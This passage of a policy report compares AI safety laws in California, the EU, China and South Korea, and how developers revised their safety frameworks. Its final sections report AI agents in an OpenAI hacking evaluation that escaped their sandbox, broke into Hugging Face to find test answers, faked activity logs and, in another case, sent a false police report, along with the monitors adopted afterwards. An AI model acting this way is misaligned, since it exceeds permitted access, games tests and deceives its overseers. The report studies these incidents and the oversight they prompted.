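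Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the other two laws were due to take effect in January. The prospect of preemption may still affect what companies do, because a developer that expects Congress to preempt state laws in 2027 has less reason to build an audit programme for Illinois. If Congress passed a three-year preemption that year that covered frontier safety laws, Illinois could not require its first audits until 2030.

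## Binding rules in China and South Korea

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a developer has to assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires such a check before release. However, the Chinese tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers and hardly cover weapons, hacking or loss of control.

### Filing before release

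China's Interim Measures of July 2023 apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes them as binding regulations, with the detail set out in separate technical documents. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most general chatbots could.

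TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A provider had to run the tests and submit a report when it filed. It could build on another company's model only if that model was already on file with the regulator.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But it is partly meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

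| Item | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data | At least 96% acceptable when staff check 4,000 items or more, and 98% when software checks a tenth of the data or more |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks, with monthly updates |
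| Answers to the main bank | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500; the model refuses at least 95% of a sample |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500; the model refuses at most 5% of a sample |

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot. Its staff put 1,000 questions from the main bank to the model and read the answers. No more than 100 answers may contain a listed risk. Software then checks another sample of at least 1,000 answers. Next, the staff draw 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second. The second set covers China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so the company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political.

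The company writes the test questions itself. The standard also suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, so a high score may partly reflect that training.

After launch, the provider must have staff monitor the service, suspend users who repeatedly enter banned content, and reassess the model after important updates. It must also label generated images and video as national rules require, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and keep the systems that train a model separate from those that run it. The last two duties could reduce severe risks too, though the standard sets no figures for them.

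### What the tests changed and what they left out

The rules most likely changed how companies test content and tune refusals. The standard requires at least 200 keywords on incitement to subvert the state, a list few companies would have a commercial reason to keep. The limit on refusing legitimate questions goes beyond ordinary censorship because it forces companies to measure wrongful refusals as well as prohibited answers.

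It is harder to establish how much companies' practice changed. Chinese internet companies were already filtering political content under older rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard and may have written their existing practices into it. The assessment reports go to the regulator, so outsiders cannot compare a company's tests before and after. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that China could enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

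The rules largely left out tests for severe risks. Of the 31 listed risks, eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of other people and two unreliable answers. Terrorism and national security come under the first heading, so a question about making a bomb might count. But the list has no category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The 2024 document told providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. It required no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing the instruction. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, found in *AI Safety in China #21* that the country's first national AI security standards kept to current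 harms.

A pass mark of 90 per cent would be too low for severe risks anyway. Offensive answers one time in ten would embarrass a chatbot's developer, but usable help with a pathogen at that rate could contribute to a catastrophe.

The checks also apply to the service rather than the model, and Chinese developers often release the model itself. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers whose highly capable models anyone in the world can download. Users abroad who run a downloaded model do so without the keyword filter or the monitoring staff.

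### Voluntary promises and a national framework

Chinese companies have also made promises about severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* recorded that 17 of them endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that companies restated these commitments at a Shanghai conference in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers treated compliance as an open question, and no public scorecard has since rated it company by company. The Chinese signatories failed to publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul, which is reason to doubt that companies will keep the later commitments.

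The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-backed institute behind the commitments, also tests models, so it could supply some of the missing evidence. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, its tests found high risks in some Chinese models, but it did not name the models in most of the results, so developers that did badly had little to fear from customers or the press. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT extended its benchmark to frontier risks in 2026. If CAICT names the models in the new results, they could show which signatories improve.

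The government's document on severe risks is much more detailed than the companies' promises. TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every year since. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive their testers, hide what they can do or attack computer systems without being told to. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. It also acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy.

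None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on Chinese state television, called the framework guidance, but added that regulators could use it as a standard when they supervise companies (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). That gives companies more reason to pay attention to it than to their own commitments. But because the framework doesn't require testing, developers can still decide how thoroughly to check their models for deception or hacking ability.

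China has been slow to turn these warnings into duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the internet regulator had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI but no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The government did write a binding rule in 2026, which banned virtual partners for minors (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

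President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control" in July 2026, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* said it was unclear whether he used the term as safety researchers do.

### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek got F grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, partly because they publish so little. Zhipu and MiniMax also had to describe their business to investors when they listed their shares, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* pointed to the accounts of safety in their prospectuses. These accounts are better evidence of what the companies want investors to believe than of the tests they run.

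In August 2026 Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company worked with vetted security partners in the meantime and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. The Interim Measures and the national standard contain no such requirement. Z.ai may have acted out of caution, to avoid trouble with governments, or to advertise the model's power.

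The delay lasted only two weeks and offered no protection afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Still, Z.ai changed a release because of a dangerous capability.

ByteDance has also set up a safety department, and Moonshot AI has limited the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks, according to the autumn 2026 issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. However, *AI Safety in China #24* described tests by a state-affiliated think tank in which most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

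Concordia AI has run its own monitoring of 15 developers worldwide since 2025, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*). In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed an important threshold. These trends combine Chinese and American developers, so they cannot be used to isolate the effect of Chinese law.

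### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, deals with severe risks more directly. Under Article 32, a covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and operates a system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The duties apply only if a system meets three conditions, which the Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists:

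- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

No system is publicly known to meet all three conditions. A few American models probably pass the computing threshold, but the other two conditions require judgement. A developer could argue that its model poses no broad and serious danger, even though the risk assessment is supposed to determine whether it does. The EU's AI Act instead presumes the danger once a model crosses the Act's computing threshold.

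The penalties are also weak. The government spent the act's first year on guidance instead of punishment, an approach that Amazon's cloud division presented as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon develops AI models and would benefit if other countries copied this approach. Even after that year, the act as passed allows fines of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A fine of that size would matter less to a large developer than the publicity.

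Companies have struggled with a different part of the act, its rules for "high-impact" AI in sensitive uses such as medicine and hiring. In July 2026 they were still unsure how to tell whether a system counted as high-impact (이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026)). In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won complained that it was unclear who had which duties, and that the procedures for assigning responsibility were inadequate for accidents caused by an AI system acting by itself (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

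Article 32 has had no visible effect on safety practice so far. The American developers most likely to fall under it already assess severe risks, and California and the EU require much the same paperwork. Naver, a leading Korean developer, already had a safety framework before the act took effect.

### How far the law explains the gap

Laws may change little beyond the practices they name and test. Chinese companies must measure how often their models refuse requests, to the nearest percentage point, but no rule requires them to measure how much their models could help someone build a biological weapon. American developers expanded their safety frameworks as Californian and European deadlines approached, while the leading Chinese developers, which had no such duty at home, still had poor frameworks or none.

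The evidence supports only the weaker claim that requiring companies to pass a specific test before launch very probably gets them to run that test. It does not show that they skip other tests because the law omits them. Anthropic and OpenAI tested for severe risks before any law required it, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 when no law required it to. Chinese developers may have done less because their models were less dangerous, in which case they would do more as their models caught up, whatever the law required. Z.ai's delay fits that explanation well.

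Naming a risk in law may not be enough either. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice but got an F for risk assessment in the July index. Unless its confidential reports are much better, that grade suggests a broadly worded duty changes developers' practice less than a required test does.

China could soon provide a better comparison. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, and its framework already describes the dangers that the national standard omits. If the group wrote a standard with required tests for hacking or loss of control, researchers could compare what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published about those dangers before and after. They would need to start recording this before the first draft appeared, because these companies help to write the standards.

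## What the instruments did when developers weakened their own safety rules

Developers wrote most of their safety frameworks before any model had reached the dangerous levels the frameworks described, so the strictest promises cost little at first. As models got closer to those levels, several developers rewrote the promises. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index counted four leading companies that had weakened or dropped written promises to pause development. The main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic were these:

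| Date | Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might loosen safeguards because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" | It might do so if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No allowance for what competitors did | It may loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
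| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | The standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version uses two capability levels instead. Before releasing a model at the "High" level, OpenAI needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and for a model at the "Critical" level it needs them during development too.

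OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set four conditions on the new clause about competitors. Before loosening a requirement, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

If a competitor released a model that was expert at hacking, with only a weak filter against misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own filter as long as it stayed somewhat stronger than the competitor's. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the new framework, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier,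 writing that it might not follow its own safety protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Only voluntary codes applied to either change, because the EU's duties and SB 53 came later that year. The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and OpenAI published its reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to add stronger filters and better protect the model's weights. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

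Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protecting model weights against theft by states, once a commitment for more capable models, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

A promise to delay survives in two situations, which an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

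- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to skip a safeguard is likely to be strongest.

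Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

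The company mainly argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic is right that one company cannot control the total risk. But its argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which its critics dispute. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

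Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they also repeated the company's point that when crossing a threshold would be burdensome, the company has a reason to deny that a model has crossed it. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, though they feared that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the new transparency measures.

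On 10 February, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out (Anthropic (2026)). Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work, but it did remove a rule that was about to apply.

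In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports include some models that only its staff use. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 the company also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of its directors, request such a review.

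None of the instruments stopped or reversed the February change:

- The Seoul promise to stop if a model's risk stays above the company's threshold makes no exception for careless competitors. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, but nobody can enforce it.
- SB 53, in force for eight weeks by then, would at most have required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the company did so immediately. But it had already named a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that served SB 53, so on its own reading the law did not cover this change.
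- The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to record how and why they changed their framework and to send the AI Office the new version. Anthropic could argue that this duty, too, applied only to its compliance framework. In any case, the AI Office could not fine anyone until August.

### The statement of November 2026

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people who follow the industry had concluded that Anthropic had broken its word and that such promises now meant little. The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, just before the company sold shares to the public, when a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers,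 and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement and that the organisers cited the February change. The Center's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the Center only as a member of the coalition.

When Anthropic weakened its pledges in February, it announced the change and explained it at length. It made the May 2025 change more quietly, listing it in the policy's public changelog and calling it a minor revision. That change narrowed the security standard in the same month that the company first applied the standard to a model.

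The signatories all criticized Anthropic but probably disagreed about what should replace its promises. They included Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence development halted; Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival developer xAI. Their criticism did not stop the share sale. Ten days later, Nolan (2026) described in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* a trillion-dollar public company that was losing allies who had helped to build it.

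### Costly decisions under weaker promises

Developers that weaken their safety promises do not always make weaker safety decisions. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause. That month it also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice that summer. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra had to wait for more secure computer systems. Monitoring added roughly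 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

These steps fit the framework's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, but the framework was not the only reason for them. OpenAI cited both Astra's abilities and its models' recent break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI had a reason to say so, since planned measures look better than ones forced by an incident.

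OpenAI did not use its clause about competitors to avoid the pause. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. But it had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, so its strictest rules came up for revision as soon as a model triggered them.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers also fell short of promises they had not rewritten. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, but did not publish its model card until weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 also came out without cards that year, though xAI published one for Grok 4 in August. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on significant new models, and all three companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The companies were criticized for the late or missing cards but faced no penalty.

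California's law now requires large developers to publish their risk assessments by the day of release. Its text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), would treat the three cases differently:

- OpenAI's opinion that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would not matter, because the law goes by training computation, though the model may have been below the threshold.
- Google could call an early release experimental only if its main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. That would be hard to argue for a model that ordinary customers could use.
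- xAI's delay would break the law if Grok 4 was above the threshold, and could lead to a fine.

European law did not immediately close these gaps either, because all three models came out before the EU's duties began. Even for later models, the public may see nothing on release day, because developers send the Code's main report to the AI Office.

OpenAI has kept publishing system cards since SB 53 took effect, most recently the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, but it usually published them before the law too. Google and xAI would be a better test of the law, because in 2025 each was late to publish a card for a flagship model.

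### Whether legal duties make companies promise less

SB 53 fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to avoid precise promises. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months. Missing such a deadline could lead to a fine if it were in a framework covered by SB 53, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise only "regular" tests.

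Anthropic and OpenAI now write separate frameworks for regulators, which supports this argument because it may let them avoid fines for breaking their more ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026), for example, left the practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" in its Preparedness Framework.

However, legal risk is a poor explanation for the changes themselves. Three of the four changes in the table came before SB 53 became law and before the EU's duties began. Anthropic made the fourth after moving its legal commitments to another document, when keeping the voluntary policy strict carried less legal risk. Anthropic's stated reason, competition, fits the dates better.

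Legal risk may still have played some part in the February change, because Anthropic's voluntary policy is not fully separate from its legal obligations. The policy states that it may serve some regulatory requirements. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. A company that secretly ignored a voluntary promise could therefore be fined, which gives it a reason not to make promises it may be unable to keep.

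### What competition could not remove

When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its best-known commitment. Even if SB 53 had covered the policy, it would probably have allowed this, because it requires a justification but sets no standard for one, and pointing out that competitors don't do the same might be enough.

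The law did preserve the list of dangers that Anthropic has to consider. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all of them, and SB 53 names them in its definition of catastrophic risk. Because the state can enforce the framework, Anthropic would find it much harder to leave these dangers out of it than to stop treating them as priorities in its own policy.

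OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, then promised again a year later to assess harmful manipulation, probably because of the EU Code. This is the nearest thing to a reversal, but OpenAI renewed the promise only in the document it wrote for regulators.

The EU Code also sets a higher minimum than SB 53. A signatory must keep its framework "state-of-the-art", and must hold back a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, even if competitors are careless. Anthropic signed the Code, so in Europe it must still do something close to what it no longer promises in its own policy. However, it sets its own definition of acceptable risk, and could try to base that on what competitors have already released. The AI Office could reject such a definition, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose a fine if it does.

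## How the instruments performed when models left their test environments in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's stated reasons for pausing some of its training in August, also tested the policy instruments. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Without being told to, AI agents running on those models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

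Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company made the link on 20 July. It told the public the next day. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days. Such escapes later turned out to be fairly common. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

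### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach clearly does not fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What the law covers | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No known injury |
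| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Limited known damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

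Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the fourth kind in July and found every part of it uncertain. It was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was meant to measure hacking, so it was arguably not "designed" to provoke deception. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe.

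The case for reporting became stronger after Snow spoke. On 26 August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation in which they found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The same day OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A lawyer could now argue that the breach met all three conditions. But the emergency office did not change its position and told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

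Arnold and Llerena also noticed a circular problem: officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has grown, until they have the information a report would contain. Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

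The first federal proposal after the breach had a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited it as an example of the danger when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew of the breach.

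### European law, the June order and the voluntary codes

European law suited the breach better because the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt. But when OpenAI disclosed the incident, the AI Office would not have the power to demand answers for another 12 days. Soares reported on 30 July that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had complained that Europe's response was "silence".

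The AI Office used its new powers fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August and later questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. OpenAI had shelved the main model involved and paused training before the first request arrived, so the requests did not cause those changes, though OpenAI may have expected the requests.

Resolving the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing would not settle the whole case, because the case also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI reported that Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol with fewer safeguards than customers get, and that this use differed from the one it had put on the market.

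Order 14409's testing scheme played no visible part in the response. Officials finished its framework two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The framework covers models close to launch, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before its release, but nothing public suggests that CAISI also inspected the environment where OpenAI ran its own tests.

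The voluntary codes committed companies to little in this situation. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to share warnings about dangerous capabilities with governments. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That is consistent with the promise, but most companies would probably call the authorities after their software had broken into someone else's servers, even without such a promise. The Seoul commitments include no reporting duty, but they commit companies to act on their danger thresholds, and OpenAI soon faced questions about its thresholds.

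### Had the model reached the "Critical" level?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

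Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted several people who thought the research model had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed but noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the breach may not have involved the most serious flaws.

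Johnston's caveat applies to the first route. The second route fits the facts better, since the agents chose Hugging Face themselves and worked out how to attack it. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not well defended, because some of its users' credentials were exposed on the open internet. It could also have argued that hundreds of agents had pooled their work to do something that no single agent could.

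OpenAI made neither argument publicly in July. It did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, and it promised a review under the framework once it had finished investigating (OpenAI, 2026). By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, so development had in practice stopped. In its August account of the incident, OpenAI described the model as highly capable but did not assign it a level. It applied the Critical rating to a different model, Astra.

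A rating for the research model would still have been useful. OpenAI described the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale with a High rating, so a Critical rating would have been a reason to check how close Sol was to Critical.

The breach also reopened the February dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had argued then that its framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model only if the model could work independently for long periods. Johnston said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly" could. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not use the safeguards from its released products in all of its internal evaluations. Whether that broke the framework depends, as in February, on how one reads OpenAI's wording.

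### What the companies changed, and why

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disclosed the breach | 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement five days earlier |
| OpenAI shelved the research model | By 28 July | The breach |
| Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their own | Days after OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure and the publicity around it |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | August | The breach, and tests of Astra |
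| OpenAI required monitoring of training and tests in which its strongest models use tools | By 26 August | Its investigation of the breach |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Reported 9 October | Its discovery that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |

The last change comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

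The monitoring rule may matter most for safety. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, but had not run it on these evaluations. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Under the new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. SB 53 required OpenAI to describe how it handled risks from internal use, but not to monitor its tests.

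Victims probably had the most influence on disclosure. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and was tracing it, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection, sooner than California's or Europe's deadline would have required. Incidents took longer to emerge when no victim spoke up. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several more cases, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

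Publicity probably affected how much OpenAI said. Three days after the first disclosure, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a full account, including one from Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that included unflattering facts, such as that an internal team had seen agents get unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several chances to act.

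OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could examine. They agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they covered 7 to 13 July and Mission Local says the period began on 26 June, but neither period includes May. The public therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved and much less about what managers knew. Accounts still conflict on who noticed first. OpenAI says its own security team detected the activity, whereas the attorney general's complaint says the company has claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

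There is less evidence that investors or expected laws prompted the changes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it suspended internet access, which gave it a reason to look careful but does not prove that investors were the cause. European fines became possible on 2 August, just before OpenAI paused training, so the pause could also have been a response to the law. OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach and Astra's abilities, a simpler explanation that also accounts for the early shelving of the research model.

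### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect them better throughout development. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

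OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the false police report, because the model did not need to steal anything to send it. An attack on OpenAI's own systems would not count either, although the company's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters that July.

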